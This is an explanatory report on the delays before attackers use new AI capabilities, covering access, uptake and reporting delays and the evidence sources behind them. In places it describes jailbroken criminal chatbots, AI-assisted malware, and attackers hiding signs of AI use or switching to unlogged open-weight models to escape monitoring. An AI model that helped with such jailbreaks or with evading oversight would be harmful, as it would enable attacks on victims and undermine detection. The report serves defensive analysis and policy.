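# How long attackers take to use new AI capabilities, and whether the delay gives extra warning

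## What is the delay before attackers use a new AI capability, and why might it matter?

AI models keep gaining abilities that can help people break into computers, deceive others and steal money. Criminal hackers, fraudsters and groups that work for governments do not all start using a new ability on the day it appears. The delay matters because defenders can use it to prepare. For example, a software maker can repair flaws, a bank can change how it confirms payments, and a government can warn its hospitals.

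When a developer tests a new model and finds that it could help an attacker, the practical question is how long it will be before an attacker uses it. If the delay is two years, much of the protective work can happen after the model goes on sale, but if it is a few days, nearly all of it has to happen before. Companies and researchers have recently warned that time is short. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had called for collective action to protect critical public services with AI. A month earlier, in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers said that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had kept criminals from adopting AI, and judged that all three barriers were starting to weaken.

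### From a test to routine use

The sequence usually starts with a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of tasks and can run at scale. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift trials measure how much better people perform with the model's help. People using the model should be compared with people who have only public tools, as Amazon researchers argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This comparison matters because a model can produce alarming text that adds nothing to what anyone could already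 find.

Developers attach consequences to the results. Under OpenAI's safety rules, for instance, a model has "High" cyber capability if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before its maker has a fix.) Irregular's *Offense at Scale* reports that OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex at that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end. The date from which the delay is measured can therefore depend on a developer's judgement.

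Test results can also come late. Large uplift studies take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats this mismatch as a serious obstacle to regular testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Tests also reproduce only part of a real attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that real attackers use different tools, in messier environments, against live defenders.

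Release comes next, the date on which people outside the developer can use the model. This can mean different things. In a restricted release, the developer picks the users. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos to a small group of organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. More commonly, the developer sells access through an interface, keeps the model on its own computers, and can watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters (the "weights") and run it without the developer's supervision.

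A tool built on an AI model may be released long after the model itself, and it can let an unskilled attacker do things that previously only an expert could get the model to do. Such tools are often agent frameworks, software that lets a language model plan and run a series of computer actions with little human input. Criminals have used several free tools of this general kind, made for testing a network's defences, in real attacks; *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* names PentestGPT, HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI.

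In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when it becomes available online, when its weights become available, and when a particular kind of user could put it to work. Commey proposes this because the gaps between these dates varied widely across the five releases the paper compared. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, while the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online as soon as it announced the model in July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a lone criminal could have downloaded the weights in July and lacked the hardware to use them.

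That last date is the one that matters for attackers. The access delay is the time from the first demonstration of a capability until a given attacker can obtain it. It differs between attackers because their routes differ: a state agency might steal the weights or train a copy on the model's outputs, while a small gang waits for a free equivalent. In Commey's mathematical model each route *j* has its own random waiting time, and the attacker gets the capability by whichever route comes through first:

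*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …)

If each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, the rates add, so even a slow extra route shortens the expected wait. Suppose theft would take two years on average and waiting for a comparable free model would take one. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per year, which sum to 1.5, so the expected wait falls from one year to 1/1.5 years, or eight months.

The uptake delay is the time between when attackers can obtain a capability and when they use it in real operations. The delay may occur because they lack the skill or money to use the capability, or because they don't need it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in the near term only highly capable actors will use the most advanced AI to its full potential, while a broader group adapts commercial and open models (cited in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, 2026).

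The first milestone in uptake is first confirmed use, the earliest real operation in which direct evidence shows that attackers used AI. A later one is routine use, when many attackers use the capability as a normal part of their work. Routine use doesn't follow first confirmed use on a fixed schedule. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a paper on generative AI in the criminal underground, concludes that a purely linear model of diffusion cannot account for how sceptical much of that underground is. The public report can come at any point after the first use, and the time between the two is the reporting delay.

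### How one history gives several delays

Suppose a model learns to find flaws in a common type of office software. Every date below is invented.

| Event | Date | Time since the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation shows the capability | 1 January, year 1 | – |
| Developer sells access through an interface | 1 April, year 1 | 3 months |
| First confirmed use, by a skilled group with a paid account | 22 April, year 1 | almost 4 months |
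| Public report of that attack | 22 October, year 1 | almost 10 months |
| Another company publishes comparable weights | 1 December, year 1 | 11 months |
| Criminal sellers offer a ready-made tool | 1 March, year 2 | 14 months |
| First use by a gang without programmers | 1 April, year 2 | 15 months |
| Routine use | 1 July, year 3 | 30 months |

The length of the delay depends on which two events it is measured between. It is three weeks from the public release to the first confirmed use, and two and a half years from the evaluation to routine use. From the release of the open weights to the first confirmed use, the delay is negative, because the attack came seven months before the weights. All three figures are correct, and a headline could call any of them "the delay before attackers used AI".

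The delays for the gang without programmers depend on what counts as access. The gang could have opened an account with the developer on 1 April of year 1. If that counts, its access delay was three months and its uptake delay was a year. But if it could use the capability only once somebody sold a tool, its access delay was fourteen months and its uptake delay was one month. A figure for the delay therefore means little unless it comes with the attacker, the form of release and the two dates it is measured between.

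### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named part of this delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the first model to reach a given ability is very expensive to train, but matching it soon becomes cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to permanently prevent everyone from getting a fixed level of ability would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls and become less and less effective.

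Toner suggests treating the interval as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. For cybersecurity, that might mean educating operators of power and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. The buffer starts when a leading model has the capability, or earlier if forecasters can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available. Better forecasting would start the buffer earlier, and modest delays to open releases would end it later, so either would lengthen it.

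Current estimates suggest that the buffer for cyber capabilities is short. The UK AI Security Institute, cited by Commey, found that leading open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's tests between January and September 2025. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates it at about eight months, based on past trends. These figures compare release dates, so they exclude any time between a developer's first private demonstration and the closed model's release, and any warning from forecasts.

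They also leave out the uptake delay, which is a separate quantity. Toner's buffer is a kind of access delay, because its start and end both depend on who can get the capability, not on whether anyone has attacked with it. The buffer ends when more or less anyone can get the capability.

Whether this delay adds to the buffer depends on the attacker. In the invented history, the buffer lasts eleven months, from the evaluation to the release of comparable open weights. The gang without programmers attacks four months after the buffer ends, so its slow uptake gives its victims four extra months. The skilled group attacks seven months before the buffer ends, so its victims get less than the full buffer.

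Toner raises a worse case as a caveat, in which someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would then have the model before anyone knew what it could do. The access delay would be close to zero, and defenders would have time only if uptake were slow.

### What society does with the time

A buffer is useful only if someone uses the extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time but does not cure the disease. They point out that restricting access also delays benefits, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. A hospital or a water utility needs staff, money and tested tools before it can benefit from early access to a model.

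*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding what to do. It describes a causal chain of five steps: development of a capability, diffusion to users, harmful use, initial harm, and wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider impact follows if, say, the files describe weapons and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state.

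Most safety measures for advanced AI act on the first two steps, by changing what developers build or who may have it. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act later, reducing the damage without trying to stop the capability from spreading. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive, for example by keeping staff contact details off the web. Defence stops harmful use from succeeding, through staff training or tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a successful break-in, and they suggest planting false documents among the real ones.

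In this chain, access delay falls between development and diffusion, and uptake delay falls between diffusion and use. The framework puts the steps in order but doesn't give their durations, and which measures are feasible depends on how long the steps take. Four months might be enough to train staff, but it will not be enough to replace a power grid's control systems.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the responses and measure whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide information for the first step before deployment, while data on real usage and incidents become available only afterwards. The cycle can be slow, and they note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms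 were widely understood.

The idea has since gained support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Practice seems to lag behind, as Mengesha finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on evaluations and deployment gates and neglect the capacity to respond once prevention has failed. The delay is also less useful to developing countries, most of which lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030, according to the position piece *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*.

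### Slow attackers, or unseen ones

The more hopeful of two opposed expectations is that attackers are slow to use new AI capabilities, so defenders get more time than the release date suggests. How much of that time they can use as warning is a separate question. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that most attackers are not adopting generative AI yet because their existing methods are easier. They can already buy malware, phishing kits and access to company networks as services for less than it would cost to build the same things with AI, and ransomware gangs succeed often enough with their present methods. Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, drawing on a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, also found cybercriminals struggling to adopt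 AI, mostly because they lacked skills or resources. If that holds, a capability could be on sale for a long time before most potential victims faced attacks that used it.

Some doubt that the delay gives extra warning because they expect the first attacker to act quickly and unseen. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders because they are willing to take risks and accept collateral damage. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also says that defenders' adoption often lags behind attackers' timelines. Egan and Nie add that Anthropic caught a Chinese campaign in 2025 only because the attackers were using Anthropic's own platform, and they expect the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. A skilled group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with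 any AI company, and such groups rarely discuss their methods on the forums that researchers read. On this view, a year without reported attacks after a release is weak evidence that attackers have held off, and the first victims may have had no warning.

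## How do investigators learn that attackers use AI, and how late?

Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. A convincing email could come from a chatbot or from a fluent criminal, and malicious code does the same damage whoever wrote it. Investigators therefore depend on traces that attackers leave elsewhere. Different parties hold the main kinds of trace, and each kind can mislead investigators about when attackers first used a capability.

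| Evidence | Who controls it | Whom it misses | Why it can date first use too early | Why it can date first use too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage logs | The AI company | Attackers who run models themselves | A request for help may never lead to an attack | The company may notice or publish months later |
| Forensic work after an attack | The victim and any firm the victim hires | Attackers who leave no sign of AI | Investigators may mistake a person's code for a model's | Most victims keep quiet |
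| Underground forums | Forum owners and members | Skilled groups, which rarely post | Sellers and members boast | Groups may use a method long before anyone discusses it |
| Public attack tools | The tools' developers | Attackers with private tools | A tool can be public for months before anyone attacks with it | Attackers may have had private equivalents earlier |
| Seized or exposed attacker computers | Police or the security firm that got in | Careful attackers | Files may show preparation only | Discovery depends on luck |

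### Inside the AI companies' logs

When attackers use a model through its developer's website or paid interface, the developer can see in its logs exactly what they asked for and when. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates these logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes some of the more than 40 abusive networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, when it began publishing such cases.

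An AI company's logs cover only what attackers do on its platform. In one of OpenAI's cases, Russian-speaking criminals asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own. OpenAI thinks they probably assembled the pieces into malware elsewhere, but could not verify this. In another case, the activity of Korean-language accounts resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in that campaign. Investigators can use such logs to date a request, but the first real operation may have come weeks later or not happened at all.

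Outside evidence sometimes links an account to a real operation. In one cluster of Chinese-language accounts, the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

Attackers also split their work between different companies' models. In the cases summarised in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their schemes with other models. The Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and OpenAI could not find out whether the group did so. OpenAI connected one propaganda operation to an actor it had already banned only because Anthropic had published its own findings on that actor.

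Attackers who host a capable open-weight model themselves leave no record with an outside company, because they can use AI entirely offline, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. But many people rent such models from hosting companies, which can keep logs and suspend customers just as a developer can.

Investigators can therefore use a log to show that somebody had used a model by a certain day, but they can't conclude from an empty log that nobody had.

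### What attackers leave behind

After a break-in, specialists examine the malware and the victim's system records. The best evidence of AI use is malware that contacts a language model, such as LAMEHUG, which queried a model during attacks to generate new code. Weaker signs include code comments in a chatbot's style and an intruder acting faster than a person could type, though ordinary scripts are fast too. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that attackers can fake or remove such signs. OpenAI saw a simple version of this when a scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a mark of AI writing.

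Victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, according to a US Department of Justice figure cited in the same essay, and many investigations don't go deep enough to establish whether AI played a part. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to classify how common AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms had become, but gave no classification because no available source sorts breaches by how much AI the attackers used. The study also found that actual breaches made up about 87% of the incidents reported by large organisations in one period and 96% in another. It suggests that these figures mostly reflect which incidents organisations choose to report, rather than how often attacks succeed. If so, failed early attempts to use AI would usually go unrecorded.

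Some firms can combine forensic evidence with logs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report from its threat intelligence group, draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, as well as activity in its Gemini models and separate research. Google can therefore sometimes see both what an attacker asked Gemini for and what happened to the victim. Few other organisations have both kinds of data, so outsiders can rarely check its findings.

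The fullest evidence comes from attackers' own computers. Gambit Security got into one attacker's private servers and obtained the standing instructions, permissions file and project folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Check Point Research monitored servers on which someone was developing malware called VoidLink, and used internal documents there to reconstruct the developer's use of AI and the timeline of the work. Such finds can give precise dates even if the attacker ran an open-weight model. But they depend on somebody's mistake or a successful raid, so most of what we learn from them is about careless attackers. The VoidLink files also date only the writing of the malware, not any attack that used it.

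### What criminals discuss and what they can download

Forums and marketplaces show what criminals want, what they will pay for and which tools are on sale. Google's analysts, for example, have found people selling "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Forums are also one of the few places where researchers can observe attackers deciding against AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* summarises a study by Dupont and colleagues, who collected conversations from January to July 2025 and found active debate about which models to adopt, with general scepticism about their value for attacks. That evidence is now well over a year old. Forum posts also rarely concern an identifiable attack, and many of the tools on offer are poor products whose sellers want a quick sale.

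Public attack tools are easier to date because they appear online on a known day. Anyone can test them to establish the minimum that attackers can do. It is only a minimum because skilled groups probably have better tools of their own, and some developers withhold parts of theirs. The maker of HexStrike-AI, for example, held back some of its toolset for fear of helping attackers.

A tool's publication doesn't show that attackers have used it. The security writer Daniel Miessler keeps an index of free frameworks for AI agents that attack computers. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) reported that the index held 154 frameworks in November 2026. Public reports placed 14 of them in real attacks, by 26 groups, and linked 7 to confirmed breaches. There was no public evidence that the other 140 had been used in an attack. Some of those may be useless to criminals, and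 others may be in use by people nobody has caught. Either way, assuming that criminals began using a framework when it was published would have been wrong, or at least unsupported, for about nine in ten of them.

### The AI Hacking Incidents ledger

Miessler also built *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It combines reports from AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. Each entry has one of three grades.

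| Grade | Entries | What the grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as usage logs, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that contacts a model |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that a model seems to have written |
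| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

The grades are about whether attackers used AI, so a "confirmed" entry may describe an attack in which AI made little difference. A single organisation's claim can also be enough for confirmation. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through other incident databases. In 170 entries nobody has named the model, so the delay from that model's release can't be measured.

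The ledger counts published reports, as its introduction stresses. One report can cover a campaign with hundreds of victims, and an attack that nobody wrote up does not appear. The rise from 80 entries in 2025 to 177 in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether attacks became more common, or by how much. Two invented examples illustrate this. If there were 400 AI-assisted attacks in each year, the share reported publicly would have grown from 20% to about 44%. If there were 200 attacks in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, that share would have fallen from 40% to about 18%.

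Better reporting may explain some of the growth. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, quotes a security executive who thinks disclosure rules, insurance requirements and better detection are all bringing more incidents to light. Anthropic likewise says that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk it measured among banned accounts. Better reporting and detection seem unlikely to explain all of the growth, because the tools also became much more capable and widespread over the same period, but the ledger can't separate the two effects.

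The early entries show how much the record depends on who was publishing. All five entries from 2023 involve cloned voices or faked faces, which victims and police can notice without access to anyone's logs. The ledger's first entries on hackers using ChatGPT cover five state-linked groups and are all dated February 2024, the month OpenAI began its public threat reporting. The groups are unlikely to have all started that month, so the date probably marks the disclosure, and they had presumably been using ChatGPT for some time before.

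### How reporting delay distorts the dates

A reader who counts the time from a capability's release to the first public report of its misuse is adding together two separate delays:

apparent delay = true uptake delay + reporting delay

In the invented example above, a skilled group attacked three weeks after the model went on sale, and the public heard about it six months after the attack. The public report came almost seven months after the model went on sale, so the delay looks nearly ten times as long as it was. Someone who knew only the date of the report might conclude that defenders had half a year to prepare instead of three weeks.

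Reports sometimes appear months after the activity they describe. According to CyberInsider, the September issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an intrusion from the second quarter of the year. The issue came out on 8 September, between ten weeks and a little over five months after the intrusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June 2026, examined accounts that Anthropic had banned as far back as March 2025.

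Part of the delay comes from publishing schedules. If a company publishes its findings every three months and cases arise evenly through the period, the schedule alone adds six or seven weeks on average. Google's reports in 2026 came out in February, May, September and November. Detection and investigation add further delay, as does any wait to protect a victim or a police inquiry.

If the publisher gives the date of the attack, readers can subtract the reporting delay for that case, but they still can't be sure that the case was the first. Suppose one gang uses a capability in January but nobody reports it until December, while another gang uses it in June and a security firm reports that in July. From July to December, the earliest publicly known use will be the one in June. A well-documented attack therefore gives only an upper limit on how long attackers took to start using the capability.

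Reporting delay also makes the most recent months look quieter than they were. The ledger of 17 November could include only attacks from autumn 2026 that somebody had already found and published. A shortage of reported attacks using a model released in September would therefore not be evidence that attackers had ignored it.

### Claims that run ahead of real use

Observers also make the opposite error and underestimate the delay. On 27 August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month, to write malicious scripts as it ran. Anyone who mistook this for a real attack would have concluded that criminals took only about three weeks to build ransomware with a new model.

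PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traces the confusion over its origin to that upload. ESET had described the program as a proof of concept from the start and had not seen it in any attack. After hearing from the researchers, it added a correction but kept the description "first known". The prototype is good evidence that such ransomware was possible in August 2025, but it is not evidence that criminals were using it.

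Databases can repeat this kind of confusion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI monitor that covers hazards as well as incidents. Its entry for PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), makes clear that nobody deployed the program maliciously, but someone who only counted entries would miss that.

Attackers exaggerate too. After a breach of the education platform Canvas in April 2026, the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse figures that Stevenson reports. The true number may well lie in between, because the filings were also incomplete, with only 15 for a service that has more than 8,000 client institutions. A forum member who boasts of an AI tool has the same motive to exaggerate, and there may be no filings to check the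 boast against. The ledger therefore lists an attack as only "suspected" when the evidence is the attacker's own claim.

General statements from experts are limited evidence of when attackers adopted an AI capability. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying in September 2026 that "we can assume" all threat actors use AI in some capacity. Hultquist sees a great deal of evidence, so this is an informed judgement, but it is still an assumption and doesn't give a date on which any particular capability became routine.

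### Who gains from publishing

Almost all of this evidence belongs to companies with something to sell. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls AI companies' misuse reports marketing, meant to show customers that the company detected an abuse, stopped it and added safeguards. OpenAI's October 2025 report fits that description in places. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave the attackers novel capabilities, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. Both statements may be true, but only OpenAI has the data to check them.

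Security vendors have a different incentive, because frightening threats help them sell protection. On 16 November 2026, Google released a new issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), with a link to a product demonstration above the findings. The same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented attackers' move towards autonomous attacks alongside the company's defensive product.

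These interests can bias the dates in different directions. A security vendor gains by announcing the "first" attack of some kind, which can make uptake look faster than it was. An AI company may prefer to wait until it has closed the attackers' accounts and fixed its safeguards before reporting a case, which adds to the reporting delay. Companies can also leave a case out, and outsiders would not know.

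Forrester still advises security teams to read the reports, because only the AI companies have this view of attackers and teams that dismiss the reports as hype will miss useful information. That advice seems right, but the same document often contains both strong and weak evidence. A specific case with dates, technical evidence and confirmation from a second organisation deserves much more trust than a vendor's percentage or a headline about a new era.

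### Will attackers become harder to see?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that the best sources are likely to deteriorate. Attackers will probably leave the AI companies' platforms if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if ordinary attacks don't need the strongest models. There are signs of the first two. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with very strict limits on cyber misuse. Such limits make attacks harder, but they also give attackers a reason to switch to models whose use nobody logs.

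The other sources could weaken as well. Forum members may move to private channels, toolmakers may sell their work instead of giving it away, and better models may leave fewer traces during an intrusion.

In late 2025, Google analysts predicted in The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses* that attackers would avoid mainstream public models when searching for unknown flaws or automating intrusions, so Google would be unable to observe the change. They also thought that the most sophisticated groups would adopt AI quickly and be the hardest to observe. The prediction did not hold for at least one group, because the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 ran on Anthropic's own platform. It is hard to tell how many other groups behaved as predicted, because their activity would not appear in the logs of mainstream AI providers.

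However, the ledger more than doubled in 2026, and the essay itself predicts that defenders will collect more data as AI attacks become more common. Investigators can also use AI agents to search far more system records than people could read. So it's quite possible that the public will learn more about ordinary attackers and less about the most capable ones.

If skilled groups become harder to detect, reporting delays will grow and some first uses will never come to light. Attackers would then appear to take longer to adopt new capabilities even if they were adopting them faster, and defenders might think they had gained warning time when they had lost it.

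The essay recommends that governments and philanthropic funders pay for better forensic methods, and that governments set up an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share what they know about attacks by AI agents. It also suggests honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract such agents and record what they do. A honeypot gives its owner timestamped evidence without relying on an AI company or a victim, even when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware.

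## How soon did criminal hackers use chatbots and coding assistants?

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022, so most criminals could try it that day. Three weeks later, on 21 December, an underground forum member called USDoD shared a program that could encrypt files and said it was a first attempt at writing a script. When another member said the code looked like OpenAI's, USDoD confirmed that an OpenAI tool had helped finish it. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described this post and two others. On 29 December someone shared a simple program that collects documents from a computer and sends them elsewhere, and on New Year's Eve someone posted code for the payment system of a black-market website. The report came out on 6 January 2023, six to sixteen days after the posts.

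These delays are very short, but they run only from the release of ChatGPT to an experiment. Discussing a tool, making something with it and using the result against a victim are separate steps, and Check Point's cases reached only the second. Its analysts confirmed that the document stealer did what its author claimed. USDoD's program had errors that somebody would have had to fix before it could have become ransomware. Check Point Research did not report a victim in any of the three cases.

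USDoD's case is still informative because USDoD was an active criminal who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies but had little programming ability. The security writer Bruce Schneier was mainly concerned about such people. In *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, Schneier (2023) wrote that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities. Much of the later evidence bears on whether that happened.

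### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers moved almost as quickly. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* quotes a forum post from the first quarter of 2023, at most four months after ChatGPT appeared, advertising a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff". WormGPT, the best-known product of this kind, came to wide attention that July, when Kelley's *WormGPT* (2023) described it for the email security company SlashNext. A rival, FraudGPT, went on sale the same summer.

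SlashNext's researchers had WormGPT write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice and called the results "remarkably persuasive", according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. The test did not show that criminals were using WormGPT to steal money.

Many potential buyers were unimpressed. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a forum member who warned others in 2025 that WormGPT and FraudGPT were scams. The member wrote that WormGPT had once existed, but that it only added a jailbreak to customers' requests and sent them to ChatGPT. People who claimed to have built a similar product admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that it ran on GPT-J.

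GPT-J, an open-weight model, came out in June 2021, almost a year and a half before ChatGPT. If the sellers were telling the truth about using it, criminals could have downloaded the model long before anyone packaged it for them. ChatGPT's fame, rather than any new technical ability, seems to have created the market.

The products kept appearing, but few became popular. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them in 50 forum threads from the first seven months of 2025, and only six came up more than twice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that discussion of such products had been declining since early 2024. It also found many requests for free access, but no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn hacking or to write working tools. So criminals could buy a chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release, but that is little evidence of when they got any use out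 of one.

### The first malware that looked AI-written

In 2024 analysts began to find code in real attacks that they judged a language model had written. In April the security firm Proofpoint described a criminal group's email attack on German organisations. One script had a tidy, very specific comment above each part, as chatbot code often does, and Proofpoint suspected that the group had used a model to write or rewrite it. In September HP's researchers reported similar signs in an attack on French speakers, where comments explained the code almost line by line.

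Proofpoint's report came about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. The evidence in both cases was the style of the code, so neither counts as a first confirmed use. In both attacks, the scripts that a model seems to have written only delivered malware that other people had written and that was already in circulation.

Criminals probably started sooner than the sixteen-month estimate suggests. Analysts would not have noticed anyone who deleted the comments or who only asked ChatGPT to fix a single error. Cisco Talos' *Spy vs spy* says that the overwhelming majority of the benefits of generative AI are impossible to determine from finished malware. Analysts could therefore have missed a lot of use in 2023.

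### How much criminals talked about AI

Forums provide a longer record than malware samples. *All the Pieces Matter!*, by Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), gives a detailed history of a single forum. It covers a different place and period from Dupont and colleagues' work and the study from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, which also differ from each other.

| Study | Where | Period | Material on AI |
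|---|---|---|---|
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine fraud-related communities on the forum Dread | February 2018 to January 2026 | 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments |
| *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* | A database of more than 100 million posts from many forums and chat channels | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | 97,895 threads up to December 2025 that matched a broad keyword search, with a sample of 3,203 for close reading |
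| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, from beginners' sites to invitation-only ones | January to July 2025 | 163 threads with 2,264 messages |

Dread is a large, Reddit-like English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor. Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts from nine of its communities. They ordered these communities by the stage of fraud they cover: hacking tools, stolen card data, fraud methods, forged identities, exploitation of bank accounts and money laundering. They searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "WormGPT" and "deepfake".

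AI mentions rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterward. The second figure comes from dividing 1,019 mentions by 35 months, but the paper's stated dates give a period of 38 months, which lowers the rate to 26.8 and the increase from twentyfold to about nineteenfold. A larger problem is that the most common match, with 375 hits, was the word "ChatGPT", which nobody could have used before the product existed, so the count was bound to rise. AI mentions made up only 0.3% of all posts and comments over the whole period.

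The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. The first mention in the community about exploiting bank accounts came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the money-laundering community came in February 2025, after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these figures as a preliminary estimate of how long AI takes to spread from technical discussion to the people who carry out frauds. If the estimate held up, anyone watching the hacking community would have more than a year's notice.

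But the 18-month gap rests on three mentions and the 27-month gap on five. If the three mentions had fallen at random across the 38 months, the chance that all three would come after month 18 is (20/38)³, or about 15%, so a gap of that length could easily be an accident. The chance that five independent mentions would all come after month 27 is (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2%, which looks much more convincing. However, all five were comments rather than opening posts. If they came from one conversation, they count as a single event, and the chance rises to 11/38, or 29%.

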